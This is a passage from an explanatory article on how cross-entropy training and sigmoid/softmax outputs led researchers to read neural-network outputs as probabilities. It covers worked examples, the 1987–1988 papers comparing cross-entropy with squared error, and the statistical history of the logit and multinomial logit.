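# Softmax confidence as predictive uncertainty: how cross-entropy training led to reading network outputs as probabilities

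## Sigmoid, softmax, likelihood and cross-entropy

Softmax confidence is the largest class probability that a neural network computes for an input, used as a measure of how certain the prediction is. A network that sorts photographs of animals might give 0.92 to "cat" and divide the other 0.08 among the remaining classes, and most users will take this to mean that there is a 92% chance the animal is a cat. This interpretation developed between about 1987 and 1991, when researchers began to end their networks with a sigmoid or softmax function and train them with cross-entropy loss. Both practices are still standard in image recognition and in the large language models behind chatbots. Whether the interpretation is justified depends on what the output function and the loss each do.

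### Classifiers and logits

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might classify an email as "spam" or "not spam". For a language model, the input is the text so far, and each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next is a class. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, treats next-word prediction as classification with one class for each word in the vocabulary.

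A neural classifier computes a score called a logit for each class. A logit can be any real number, and a higher one favours its class. The logits depend on the input and on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers. Developers collect a training set of inputs labelled with their correct classes, and an algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps so that the logits come to favour those labels.

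Jurafsky and Martin give an example small enough to check by hand. Their classifier judges whether a film review is positive from six features of the text. For their sample review, these are the number of words from a list of positive words (3, with weight 2.5), the number from a list of negative words (2, weight −5.0), whether "no" occurs (1 for yes, weight −1.2), the number of first- and second-person pronouns (3, weight 0.5), whether there is an exclamation mark (0 for no, weight 2.0), and the logarithm of the review's length (4.19, weight 0.7). Multiplying each feature by its weight, then adding the products and a constant of 0.1, gives a logit of 0.833 in favour of "positive". A deep network also takes a weighted sum of this kind at the end, but it first computes its own features through many layers.

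### Sigmoid and softmax

A logit of 0.833 is plainly no probability, since nothing in the weighted sum keeps it between 0 and 1. When there are only two classes, one logit is enough, and the sigmoid function squeezes it into that range:

sigmoid(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a))

A logit of 0 gives 0.5, large positive logits give values near 1, and large negative ones give values near 0. For the film review, the sigmoid gives 0.70 for "positive", which leaves 0.30 for "negative". If p is the output, the inverse function is a = log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Statisticians had long called this quantity the "logit", which is where the score gets its name. Reading a sigmoid's output as a probability therefore implicitly means reading the score as log odds.

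With three or more classes the softmax function takes over. It exponentiates every logit, which makes all of them positive, and divides each by the total, which makes them sum to one:

pₖ = exp(aₖ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

The sigmoid is a special case. With two classes, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(a₁) gives

p₁ = exp(a₁) / (exp(a₁) + exp(a₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁ − a₂))) = sigmoid(a₁ − a₂)

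so a two-class softmax is a sigmoid of the difference between the logits. Softmax also builds in an assumption, that exactly one class is correct. Where several labels can apply to the same input (a photograph with both a cat and a dog in it), the usual practice, as the online textbook chapter Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* notes, is a separate sigmoid for each label, and the outputs then need not sum to anything in particular.

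For a network with three classes and logits (2, 1, 0), the exponentials are about 7.389, 2.718 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.107, gives the softmax outputs (0.665, 0.245, 0.090).

Adding the same constant to all three logits doesn't change the softmax outputs. Logits of (102, 101, 100) give the same outputs as (2, 1, 0), because adding 100 multiplies every exponential by exp(100), and this factor cancels in the division. The outputs therefore depend only on the differences between logits. Each difference is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two outputs. The logit for class 1 is one higher than the logit for class 2, so its output is e, or about 2.718, times as large.

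Multiplying the logits by a positive number other than 1 changes the softmax outputs but not their ranking. Doubling the logits from (2, 1, 0) to (4, 2, 0) gives (0.867, 0.117, 0.016), raising the top output from about two thirds. Halving them to (1, 0.5, 0) lowers it to 0.506. The network makes the same choice in each case, so its accuracy does not change. Engineers rescale logits deliberately by dividing them all by a number called the temperature. Because accuracy depends only on the order of the outputs, it does not measure how sharp they are.

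### Likelihood and cross-entropy

Training fixes the sharpness, and the standard account of training uses likelihood. Suppose a coin lands heads three times in four tosses. If its chance of heads is h, the probability of that particular sequence is h³(1 − h). This is 0.0625 for a fair coin and 0.105 for h = 0.75, which gives the highest value of any h. When the tosses are held fixed and h varies, the expression is called the likelihood of h. Fisher (1935), in *The Logic of Inductive Inference*, defined likelihood as a function of the unknown parameters proportional to the probability of the whole sample. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make this function largest. Ronald Fisher, the British statistician, introduced the method in 1912 but, according to Edwards (1997), in *What Did Fisher Mean by “Inverse Probability” in 1912–1922?*, gave it its present name only in 1922, a year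 after defining "likelihood" to clarify what he meant. The new word distinguished the likelihood of a parameter value from its probability. In the coin example, 0.105 is the probability of the tosses if h is 0.75, not the probability that h is 0.75.

For a classifier, the weights correspond to h and the training labels to the tosses. Treating each label as the outcome of a chance process lets one write down the probability of the observed labels given the inputs, and hence a likelihood for the weights. This assumption can seem odd at first, and lecture notes from the University of Cambridge anticipate the objection that a picture of a cat simply shows a cat, so there is nothing random about its label.

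The term "cross-entropy" comes from information theory, the mathematical study of communication that Claude Shannon founded. The surprisal of an outcome is the negative logarithm of its probability, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is zero for a certain outcome and rises as the probability falls. Let q be the true distribution over the classes and p the distribution that a forecaster announces. These two distributions define three quantities.

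Entropy, H(q) = −Σₖ qₖ log qₖ, is the average surprisal for someone who knows the true distribution q. It is zero when one class is certain and largest, at log K, when all K classes are equally likely.

Cross-entropy, H(q, p) = −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ, is the average surprisal of someone who relies on p while the outcomes follow q.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(q, p) = Σₖ qₖ log(qₖ / pₖ), is the cross-entropy minus the entropy, H(q, p) − H(q). It measures the extra average log loss from using p when the true distribution is q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are the same. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback–Leibler information* cites a 1951 paper by Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler for the divergence.

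Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a blurry photograph that is 60% likely to show a shirt and 40% likely to show a T-shirt. The entropy is 0.673 nats, which is the lowest cross-entropy any forecast can achieve. A forecast of 0.9 for the shirt and 0.1 for the T-shirt has a cross-entropy of 0.984 nats, and the excess of 0.311 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the forecast.

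In training, however, nobody knows the 60 and the 40. Each photograph comes with one label, which amounts to a distribution with 1 on the observed class and 0 everywhere else. All the terms of the cross-entropy but one then vanish, and what remains is −log p(y | x, w), where p(y | x, w) is the network's output for the observed class y, given the input x and the weights w. This is the cross-entropy loss for one example. The connection with likelihood now takes two lines. For N independent examples,

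likelihood of w = p(y₁ | x₁, w) × p(y₂ | x₂, w) × … × p(y_N | x_N, w)

−(1/N) log(likelihood of w) = (1/N) Σₙ −log p(yₙ | xₙ, w) = average cross-entropy loss

The logarithm increases with its argument, and the minus sign turns maximising into minimising, so the weights that minimise cross-entropy on the observed labels are the ones that maximise the likelihood of those labels.

With logits (2, 1, 0), the loss is −log 0.665 = 0.408 if class 1 is correct and −log 0.090 = 2.408 if class 3 is. The two losses differ by exactly 2, as do the two logits, because the loss always equals the logarithm of the summed exponentials (2.408 here) minus the logit of the correct class. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the output minus the label. If class 1 is correct, the slopes are (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090), and a training step changes the weights in the direction that would raise the first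 logit and lower the other two, each in proportion to its error.

Doubling the logits leaves the predicted class unchanged but changes the loss, which falls from 0.408 to 0.143 if class 1 is correct and rises from 2.408 to 4.143 if class 3 is correct. Sharper predictions lower the loss when they are right and raise it substantially when they are wrong, so the training labels influence the size of the logits as well as their order.

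Training a network by maximum likelihood doesn't guarantee that it outputs true probabilities, because the derivation of the loss already treats p(y | x, w) as the probability of the label. Dive into Deep Learning, for example, first interprets the softmax output as the conditional probability of the class and then derives the loss. A programmer who wants accuracy can't train on it directly, because the error count changes in whole-number jumps and gives no slope to follow, and so must pluck a smooth substitute "out of thin air", as University of Cambridge lecturers put it. The probability model gives a reason to choose cross-entropy. But someone who rejects that model and minimises the same formula from the same starting weights will get the same network, so any claim that its outputs match the true probabilities needs a further argument.

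### Softmax confidence

Here, "softmax confidence" means the largest softmax output, which is 0.665 for the logits (2, 1, 0) and 0.867 for (4, 2, 0). *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) uses the name for both the largest output and the entropy of all the outputs, with a minus sign on the first so that higher means less certain in either case. The two measures usually agree. When the logits in the example double, the largest output rises and the entropy falls from 0.832 to 0.441 nats. However, outputs of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same largest value, but the second has higher entropy because its remaining half is spread over more classes.

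The measure needs no extra computation and remains the usual starting point. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026), on software that picks out medical terms in clinical text, begins with the same two quantities and then adds further features, on the grounds that softmax confidence alone is not fully reliable. In a footnote to *Revisiting Explicit Regularization in Neural Networks for Well-Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty*, Joo and Chung (2020) warn that "confidence" does not have its statistical meaning here. In statistics, a confidence interval, for instance, describes how precisely the data determine an unknown quantity.

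A score can be useful for ranking answers without being a probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a network to read handwritten digits, and it misread 1.69% of the test images. A randomly chosen correctly read digit had higher softmax confidence than a randomly chosen misread one about 97% of the time, so confidence was a very good way to rank answers by how far to trust them. But it still averaged 0.86 on the misread digits, which Hendrycks and Gimpel took as a sign that softmax confidence is misleading when read by itself. This average is weaker evidence than it looks, because a forecaster who says "98%" every time, and is right 98% of the time, will also have said "98%" before each mistake. The fair test is calibration, which compares stated probabilities with how often the answers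 are correct and so requires the correct answers as well as the mistakes.

*Training Neural Networks* (Guerzhoy, 2019), a set of university lecture slides, states that softmax outputs "can be thought of as probabilities" and lists beneath this that each lies between 0 and 1 and that they sum to one. Both properties hold for any logits, including those of an untrained network with random weights. They also hold if 2 replaces e as the base. Raising 2 to the power of each logit turns (2, 1, 0) into 4, 2 and 1, and dividing by 7 gives (0.571, 0.286, 0.143), which also keeps the ranking. These properties therefore give no reason to prefer 0.665, the first output with base e, to 0.571.

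The usual mathematical definition of probability comes from the axioms that Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933. Roughly, they require that probabilities be non-negative, that the set of all possible outcomes have probability one, and that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* points out that normalised mass, length, area and volume also satisfy these axioms. For example, the shares of a cake on three plates sum to one, but they are not the chances of anything. *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018), a history of the book that contained the axioms, attributes to Kolmogorov the view that a formalism should be called "probability" only if there is an account of how it relates to the empirical phenomena that probability theory has always dealt with.

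Even a number backed by such an account might not express confidence in the everyday sense. In the Cambridge notes' coin example, three heads in four tosses give an estimate of 0.75, and so do three million heads in four million tosses, although the second estimate deserves far more trust. The notes conclude that "estimated probabilities do not measure confidence". A softmax output is likewise a single number computed from a single set of fitted weights, and it does not show how much evidence determined those weights.

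When a network outputs 0.665 for class 1, we can ask whether there is some collection of real cases of which about two thirds belong to class 1, and what in the network's training would have made its output match that proportion.

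## How cross-entropy replaced squared error, 1987 to 1988

Researchers in the mid-1980s mostly trained their networks without such proportions in mind. They gave each output a target and used backpropagation to reduce the total squared difference between outputs and targets. Backpropagation finds the slope of the error with respect to every weight by working backwards from the output layer. Researchers usually started from the version that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) set out in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*.

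For an output p and a target t, the squared error is (t − p)². The obvious targets for a yes/no question are 1 and 0, but a sigmoid reaches those values only if the weights are infinitely large. Rumelhart and colleagues therefore typically used targets of 0.9 and 0.1, and other researchers used 0.8 and 0.2. They chose these numbers for convenience, but outputs trained on them cannot be read as probabilities, because a network that fits targets of 0.8 and 0.2 perfectly will output 0.8 when the answer is certainly yes.

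### Baum and Wilczek's proposal

At a conference in Denver in 1987, Eric Baum of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Frank Wilczek, a physicist at Harvard, proposed defining a network's outputs as probabilities. Their paper, *Supervised Learning of Probability Distributions by Neural Networks* (Baum and Wilczek, 1988), proposed changing the weights to increase the log-likelihood rather than to reduce the squared error.

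Their example is medical diagnosis. The network has one input for each symptom, set to 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not, and one output for each illness. It learns from a database of diagnosed patients and should then diagnose new ones. Let p be the output for one illness in one patient, and let t be 1 if the patient has that illness and 0 otherwise. If p really is the probability of the illness, then the recorded diagnosis had probability p when t = 1 and 1 − p when t = 0. Multiplying these probabilities over all the illnesses and patients gives the likelihood of the weights, and its logarithm is

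log-likelihood = Σ [t log p + (1 − t) log(1 − p)]

where the sum runs over every illness in every patient. Suppose a patient has the first of two illnesses and the network's outputs are 0.7 and 0.2. The probability of that diagnosis is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the patient contributes −log 0.56 = 0.580 to the loss. With the minus sign, the formula is the cross-entropy loss for sigmoid outputs, and many programmers now call it "binary cross-entropy".

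The formula also covers uncertain diagnoses. If doctors put the chance of an illness at 75%, the target t can be 0.75. Baum and Wilczek justified this by replacing the patient with a set of imaginary patients who have the same symptoms. In this example there would be four, three of whom have the illness. Each target then represents a probability, so nobody has to choose a value such as 0.8 arbitrarily.

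Multiplying the probabilities together assumes that the patients are independent, and that the illnesses are independent once the symptoms are known. Geoffrey Hinton stated the second assumption explicitly in *Connectionist Learning Procedures* (1989), a survey that had circulated as a technical report in 1987. He treated each output, a number between 0 and 1, as the probability of a yes in an independent yes-or-no draw. Maximum likelihood then leads to cross-entropy again.

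The second assumption, independence, can easily fail. If a patient's symptoms show that they have exactly one of two equally likely illnesses, outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 are correct for each illness taken alone. But under independence, they imply a 25% chance that the patient has both illnesses and a 25% chance that the patient has neither, which are both impossible. The individual probabilities can still be right when the combinations are wrong, because the loss is a sum with a separate term for each illness, and each term depends only on how often that illness occurs. Baum and Wilczek's model treats each class as a separate yes/no question, so softmax is more appropriate for mutually exclusive classes.

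### Squared error as a likelihood

Hinton also asked whether squared error might be the maximum-likelihood choice under some other interpretation of the outputs. It is, and Hinton credited the result to Richard Golden, a psychologist then at the University of Pittsburgh. The model in Golden (1988), in *Probabilistic Characterization of Neural Model Computations*, treats the target as a real number scattered around the network's output according to a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a variance of one half. The probability density of a target t is then proportional to exp(−(t − p)²). Taking the logarithm and changing the sign leaves

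−log(density) = (t − p)² + constant

so the weights that maximise this likelihood are the weights that minimise squared error. Any other fixed variance would multiply the squared error by a constant and leave the best weights where they were.

A Gaussian model is reasonable for a network that predicts tomorrow's temperature, because the true temperature can be a little above or below the prediction. It is a strange model for a diagnosis, because a patient either has appendicitis or does not, yet it spreads its density over values such as 0.37 and −2. Golden called a model "misspecified" if no set of weights can make its distribution equal to that of the environment. By this definition, a Gaussian model of a yes/no label is always misspecified.

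Hinton concluded that the correct loss depends on how the outputs are most naturally interpreted. Maximum likelihood by itself therefore does not favour cross-entropy over squared error. It leads to cross-entropy if the outputs are already assumed to be probabilities of yes/no events, and to squared error if they are assumed to be the means of Gaussian distributions.

### The gradient of each loss

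The other argument for cross-entropy concerned training speed, and it rests on a short calculation. Training changes the weights through the logit a, so what matters is the slope of the loss with respect to a. The output is p = sigmoid(a), and the slope of the sigmoid is

dp/da = p(1 − p)

This is largest, at 0.25, when p = 0.5, and it approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1. For squared error, the chain rule gives

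d(t − p)²/da = 2(p − t) × p(1 − p)

For cross-entropy, the slope with respect to the output is

−t/p + (1 − t)/(1 − p) = (p − t) / (p(1 − p))

and multiplying by the slope of the sigmoid cancels the denominator:

(p − t) / (p(1 − p)) × p(1 − p) = p − t

This leaves the output minus the target, the same expression as for softmax with cross-entropy. When the target is 1, the two slopes have the following sizes.

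| Output p | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.162 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.018 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

The output in the first row, 0.001, is almost as wrong as possible, but the slope of squared error there is only 0.002, about a five-hundredth of the slope of cross-entropy. The network therefore learns very little from the examples it most needs to correct. Squared error is steepest at an output of one third, where its slope is about 0.3, and the slope shrinks in both directions from there.

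Hinton credited the cancellation to a personal communication from Steven Nowlan. He illustrated the problem with squared error by considering an output that should be 1 and rises from 0.0001 to 0.001. The squared error falls only from 0.9998 to 0.9980, but the cross-entropy falls from 9.21 to 6.91 nats because the observed answer has become ten times as probable.

In 1985, Rumelhart and colleagues noted that the factor p(1 − p) concentrates weight changes on outputs near the middle of their range, which are "not yet committed" to being on or off. They believed that this helped to keep learning stable. The factor can also limit the harm from wrong labels. Suppose a clerk enters the wrong diagnosis for a patient, and the network correctly gives that diagnosis an output of 0.001. Cross-entropy pushes the output towards the mistake at almost full strength, while squared error barely changes it.

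Baum and Wilczek also considered an example that the network already handles well. If the target is 0 and the output is a small number ε, the slope of the squared error with respect to the output is only 2ε, while the slope of the log-likelihood has size 1/(1 − ε), which is about 1. They inferred that a network learns very little from such an example under squared error but continues to learn under log-likelihood. This overstates the difference, because the weights act on the output through the sigmoid, which multiplies the slopes by ε(1 − ε) and makes them 2ε²(1 − ε) and ε. For an output of 0.01, these are about 0.0002 and 0.01, so learning slows under both losses as the output approaches its target, though much more under squared error. Under either loss, a sigmoid output cannot reach exactly 0 or 1 with finite weights.

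### Hopfield's appendicitis simulation

Baum and Wilczek reported no experiment and wrote only that their method would "very likely" be more efficient. John Hopfield, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology and Bell Laboratories, published a simulation whose results at first seem to strongly support the new loss.

In *Learning algorithms and probability distributions in feed-forward and feed-back networks*, Hopfield (1987) used outputs between −1 and 1 and converted them to probabilities by adding 1 and dividing by 2. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the network's. It has the same gradients as cross-entropy because the two differ only by the entropy of the labels, which doesn't depend on the weights.

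The simulated task was to diagnose appendicitis from eight measurements. Without noise, the first four would all be 1 in patients with appendicitis and −1 in the others, and the remaining four would be 0 in everyone. Hopfield added random noise to all eight. The network was as simple as the film-review classifier, with eight weights and a threshold. It learned from 20 cases, half of them appendicitis, and then diagnosed 200 new ones. Hopfield repeated the experiment many times to collect statistics.

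The network could learn from either of two teachers. An "oracle" knew whether each patient actually had appendicitis, while a "perfect expert" could only calculate the exact probability of appendicitis from the eight measurements. At the noise level Hopfield reported, even the perfect expert misdiagnosed 8.4% of patients, because some healthy patients had measurements typical of appendicitis and some patients with appendicitis did not.

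| Labels | Loss | Errors on new cases | Disagreement with the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle's true answer | Squared error, targets ±0.8 | 12.6% | 9.4% |
| Expert's yes/no diagnosis | Squared error, targets ±0.8 | 10.5% | 6.4% |
| Expert's probability | Kullback–Leibler divergence | 8.4% | 1.4% |

The network that learned from probabilities made no more errors than the expert. But it had both a different loss and much better labels than the other networks. A label of 0.55 shows that a case is close to the boundary, which neither "yes" nor the true answer can show. Hopfield did not try the new loss with the oracle's answers, or squared error with the expert's probabilities, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from the loss.

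The two networks trained with squared error do show that the choice of labels matters on its own. Replacing the true answers with the expert's diagnoses cut the errors from 12.6% to 10.5% while the loss stayed the same. The diagnoses worked better because some patients' true answers contradict their measurements by chance, and a few such patients in a training set of 20 can shift the weights a lot. Hopfield expected all three methods to perform equally well with enough training cases. He offered the simulation as an illustration of the value of probability knowledge when cases are few, and it is better evidence for that than for the value of cross-entropy.

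Hopfield also found a meaning for the arbitrary targets. On a scale from 0 to 1, targets of ±0.8 become 0.9 and 0.1, which Rumelhart and colleagues had used. Early in training, when the sigmoids all have nearly the same slope, squared error with these targets changes the weights in the same way as the new loss would if every label had a 10% chance of being wrong. That is a poor assumption if the real error rate is not 10%, or if some cases are recognisably harder than others. Later in training, the slopes diverge and the two losses no longer change the weights in the same way.

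### The contiguity task

Sara Solla of Bell Laboratories and Esther Levin and Michael Fleisher of the Technion in Israel compared squared error and cross-entropy more fairly in *Accelerated Learning in Layered Neural Networks* (1988). They trained networks with each loss on the same labels, starting from the same random weights.

Solla and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a string of ten binary digits contained two blocks of 1s or three. For example, 0110011100 contains two blocks and 0101101111 contains three. There are 792 strings with two or three blocks, and the network saw 100 of them in training. Each of its ten hidden units (the units between the input and the output) received only a few neighbouring digits, and Solla and colleagues varied this "receptive field" from two digits to six. Training stopped when the squared error summed over the training set fell to 0.01, or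 earlier if the network classified every unseen string correctly.

With a field width of six, training took an average of 2,147 passes through the training set with squared error and 189 with cross-entropy. The stopping rule used squared error in both cases, so cross-entropy reduced squared error about eleven times as fast, even though it did not directly minimise it. The ratio was smaller for narrower fields, with 1,995 passes against 593 at a width of three.

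These averages come from ten runs at each width, counting only runs in which the network learned the whole training set. Every run succeeded at widths of three or more, but many got stuck at a width of two. The successful runs at that width took an average of 339 passes with squared error and 84 with cross-entropy. Over all runs, the averages were nearly the same, at 1,447 for squared error and 1,445 for cross-entropy, but the cross-entropy networks learned more of the training strings, 100% on average against 95%.

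Solla and colleagues attributed the faster learning to a steeper error surface. At randomly chosen weights, the slope of the logarithmic error was about one and a half times that of the squared error. But they had also halved the step size for cross-entropy, from 0.25 to 0.125, because the larger step made the weights oscillate. Together, the steeper slope and smaller step size would make the average weight update somewhat smaller with cross-entropy. If the slopes at random weights are representative of those during training, the gain must have come mostly from having steep slopes in the right places, as the cancellation of p(1 − p) would suggest.

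Faster learning did not produce networks that generalised better. At a width of six, networks trained with either loss got 68% of the unseen strings right. Squared error did better at the smaller widths, with 95% against 91% at width three and 90% against 81% at width four. These gaps may be due to chance, since we have only averages over ten runs each, but they don't support the idea that cross-entropy generalises better. Solla and colleagues concluded that it does not, and explained that many different sets of weights fit the training strings perfectly but vary widely in how well they handle new ones. A better method of finding such a set therefore won't necessarily find one that generalises better.

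The task also can't show which loss gives better probabilities, because each string determines its number of blocks, so the correct probability is always 0 or 1. Hopfield's noisy patient data were a better test of this, despite the confusion between labels and loss.

Tsiolis, Wu and colleagues (2026) have since confirmed the speed advantage mathematically in a simplified setting. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* analyses a softmax classifier with very many classes, some much more common than others. When the inputs are noise-free, the classifier learns the common classes first under either loss, but every stage takes longer with squared error. In the final stage, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/t for cross-entropy, where t is training time, but only to 1/√t for squared error. Reducing the error by another factor of ten therefore takes ten times as long with cross-entropy and a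 hundred times as long with squared error.

### Who proposed it

The order of publication does not reliably show who had the idea first. Hopfield's paper appeared in December 1987, before the printed version of Baum and Wilczek's, but in it he cites a personal communication from them and says that they had used a logarithmic measure of this kind. Solla and colleagues cite Baum and Wilczek, as well as Hinton's 1987 report, as sources of a similar error function, and thank Hopfield for a prepublication copy of Baum and Wilczek's paper. Hinton knew Golden's result from a 1987 manuscript, *A unified framework for connectionist systems*, which appeared in *Biological Cybernetics* the following year.

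David Ackley, Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski had already used the same kind of measure in 1985 to train the Boltzmann machine, a network whose units switch on and off at random. Baum and Wilczek described the probabilistic interpretation of outputs as standard in pattern classification, and cited a 1973 textbook. The new step was to combine these ideas with backpropagation, which several people worked out at around the same time, in conversation with one another.

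Squared error was still in use in late 1988. That November, in *Fast Back-Propagation Learning Methods for Neural Networks in Speech*, Haffner, Waibel and colleagues (1988) described backpropagation using the mean squared difference between the actual and desired outputs.

### Meaning, speed and better probabilities

Haffner and colleagues dealt with the flat ends of the sigmoid differently. They added a small constant, generally between 0.01 and 0.1, to its slope so that a badly wrong output near 0 or 1 still produced a usable error signal. This could speed up learning, though they advised great care with it on difficult tasks. The speedup does not depend on reading outputs as probabilities. Someone who wants only the predicted class therefore still has a reason to choose cross-entropy, because it trains faster, but faster training does not justify trusting a confidence of 0.9.

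The likelihood argument affects how to interpret an output of 0.9. Under Baum and Wilczek's definition, an output of 0.9 for appendicitis means that nine in ten patients with those symptoms should have the illness, which a hospital could check. Outputs had no such testable meaning under the older practice of training with targets of 0.8 and 0.2.

The papers of 1987 and 1988 offered very little evidence on whether such claims would be accurate. Baum and Wilczek expected "more accurate predictions" but did not test for them, and Hopfield counted wrong diagnoses but did not compare the network's probabilities with the frequency of appendicitis. *h-calibration* (2025) compares cross-entropy and squared error more directly, in a study of recalibration, which adjusts a trained classifier's outputs to bring them closer to observed frequencies. Neither loss was consistently better for recalibration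 across 17 measures of calibration. Adjusting a finished network is easier than training one from the start, so this result does not settle which loss produces more accurate probabilities when used for training. Squared error is unlikely to be very poor at estimating probabilities, though, because its expected value, like that of cross-entropy, is lowest when the outputs equal the true class probabilities.

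## The softmax layer and its statistical ancestors

Squared error and cross-entropy both work with any outputs between 0 and 1, however the network computes them, so neither is a reason to use exponentials in the last step. The best reason comes from Bayes' rule, which leads directly to the sigmoid and softmax formulas.

### Two Gaussian classes

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a class once an input x is known. It combines the prior P(k), which is how common class k is overall, with the density p(x | k), which is how often members of class k produce inputs like x. For two classes,

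P(1 | x) = p(x | 1)P(1) / [p(x | 1)P(1) + p(x | 2)P(2)]

The left-hand side is the class posterior, the true probability of the class given the input. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by p(x | 1)P(1) gives

P(1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a)), where a = log [p(x | 1)P(1) / (p(x | 2)P(2))]

This is the sigmoid of the log odds a. The step assumes only that the densities are positive, so any class posterior strictly between 0 and 1 can be written this way. A substantive assumption enters only when a classifier computes a in a particular way, such as by a weighted sum of the inputs.

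For some data the weighted sum is exactly right. Suppose a blood measurement follows a Gaussian distribution with mean +1 in people who have an illness and mean −1 in people who do not. Both distributions have variance 1, and the two groups are equally large. The priors cancel, as do the constants in front of the two densities, which leaves

a = −(x − 1)²/2 + (x + 1)²/2 = 2x

The x² terms cancel because the variances are equal. At x = 0.5 the log odds are 1 and the sigmoid gives 0.731. This output is a proportion of a definite group, since about 731 of every 1,000 people with a measurement close to 0.5 have the illness.

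If only one person in ten has the illness, the priors add log(0.1/0.9) = −2.197 to the log odds. The same measurement of 0.5 then gives a 0.232 probability of illness. The slope stays at 2, so a change in how common the classes are affects only the constant term.

With several measurements, the log odds are still a weighted sum as long as both classes have the same covariance matrix S, which records how much the measurements vary and how they vary together. If the class means are m₁ and m₂, the weights are S⁻¹(m₁ − m₂).

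Unequal variances break this pattern. If the standard deviation is 1 in the ill and 2 in the healthy, the log odds become −0.375x² + 1.25x + 0.318. Illness is then more likely than health only when x is between about −0.24 and 3.57, because very high measurements come more often from the more widely scattered healthy group. A sigmoid applied to a weighted sum of x can't reproduce this, but a network with hidden units can approximate it. Ito and Srinivasan (2001), in *Bayesian decision theory on three layered neural networks*, proved that d + 1 hidden units are enough to approximate any quadratic log odds in d inputs with arbitrarily small average squared error. They also note that the log odds are linear or quadratic for many familiar distributions, including the binomial and gamma as well as the Gaussian. Their proof guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find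 them.

The derivation also shows why the choice of base e is harmless. A network that used powers of 2 could produce the same outputs with logits 1.44 times as large, and training would adjust the weights accordingly.

### Several Gaussian classes

For any number of classes, let aₖ = log [p(x | k)P(k)]. Bayes' rule then reads

P(k | x) = exp(aₖ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

which is softmax. The exponentials are there because Bayes' rule multiplies densities by priors while a logit adds up evidence, and exponentials turn sums into products. If the classes are Gaussian with variance 1 and means mₖ, each logit contains the same term −x²/2, which cancels in the division. What remains is linear in x:

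aₖ = mₖx − mₖ²/2 + log P(k)

For three equally common classes with means −2, 0 and 2, the class posteriors are 0.107, 0.787 and 0.107 at x = 0, and 0.009, 0.495 and 0.495 at x = 1. The middle class's posterior is highest at x = 0 and falls in both directions.

No single sigmoid of a weighted sum can follow that rise and fall, because it can only increase or only decrease with x. Softmax can follow it with linear logits because the other classes' exponentials grow in the denominator. Ito and Srinivasan point out more generally that the log odds of one class against all the rest are not a polynomial, even when the log ratio of every pair of classes is. Separate sigmoids therefore need a more complicated network to represent the same class posteriors.

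### Logistic regression

According to *The origins and development of the logit model* (Cramer, 2003), the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst devised the sigmoid to describe population growth, long before anyone used it for classification. He published it in three papers between 1838 and 1847. Its input was time, and its output was a country's population as a fraction of the largest it could ever reach, not a probability. The curve fit past figures for France and Belgium very well, but Verhulst's first estimate of Belgium's limit was 6.6 million, and the country had 10.2 million inhabitants by 2003. Chemists later used the same curve for reactions whose product speeds up the reaction.

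In 1944 Joseph Berkson, chief statistician at the Mayo Clinic, proposed using the curve for experiments that measure how many organisms die at each dose of a poison. The input was now the dose and the output was the probability of death. Berkson also coined the word "logit", by analogy with "probit", a term from an established method that used the cumulative Gaussian distribution instead.

Supporters of the probit explained the probability of death as the proportion of insects whose tolerance lies below the dose, assuming that each insect has a fixed tolerance and that tolerances follow a Gaussian distribution. Many statisticians thought the logit inferior because it lacked a comparable explanation. The dispute made little practical difference, because the two curves almost coincide when suitably scaled, especially between probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. David Finney, who wrote the standard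 textbook on probits, eventually accepted that what mattered was how the probability depended on the dose.

From the late 1950s, David Cox and other statisticians replaced the single dose with a weighted sum of several variables. This is logistic regression, and the six-feature film-review classifier is an example. As Cramer describes it, researchers mostly used the method as a convenient tool, without a theory of the process behind the data. The two-Gaussian derivation supplies one possible process, but the method requires only that the log odds be a weighted sum, which can also be true of data that are far from Gaussian.

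### The multinomial logit

The multinomial logit, which extends logistic regression to several classes, has the same formula as softmax. John Gurland and two colleagues published it in 1960 for biological experiments. David Cox and Nathan Mantel arrived at it separately in 1966, as did the econometrician Henri Theil in 1969 while trying to model shares. Like probabilities, shares of a total must be positive and sum to one, but they need not represent the chance of anything.

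Daniel McFadden, an economist, gave the formula a theory while working on a Californian public transport project in the early 1970s. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) sets out the argument. Each commuter chooses whichever way of travelling has the highest utility for them. The utility of option i is vᵢ, which depends on things the analyst has recorded, such as travel time, cost and the commuter's income, plus a personal term that the analyst can't see. If the unseen terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side), the probability that a randomly drawn commuter with those recorded characteristics chooses option i is

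P(i) = exp(σvᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(σvⱼ)

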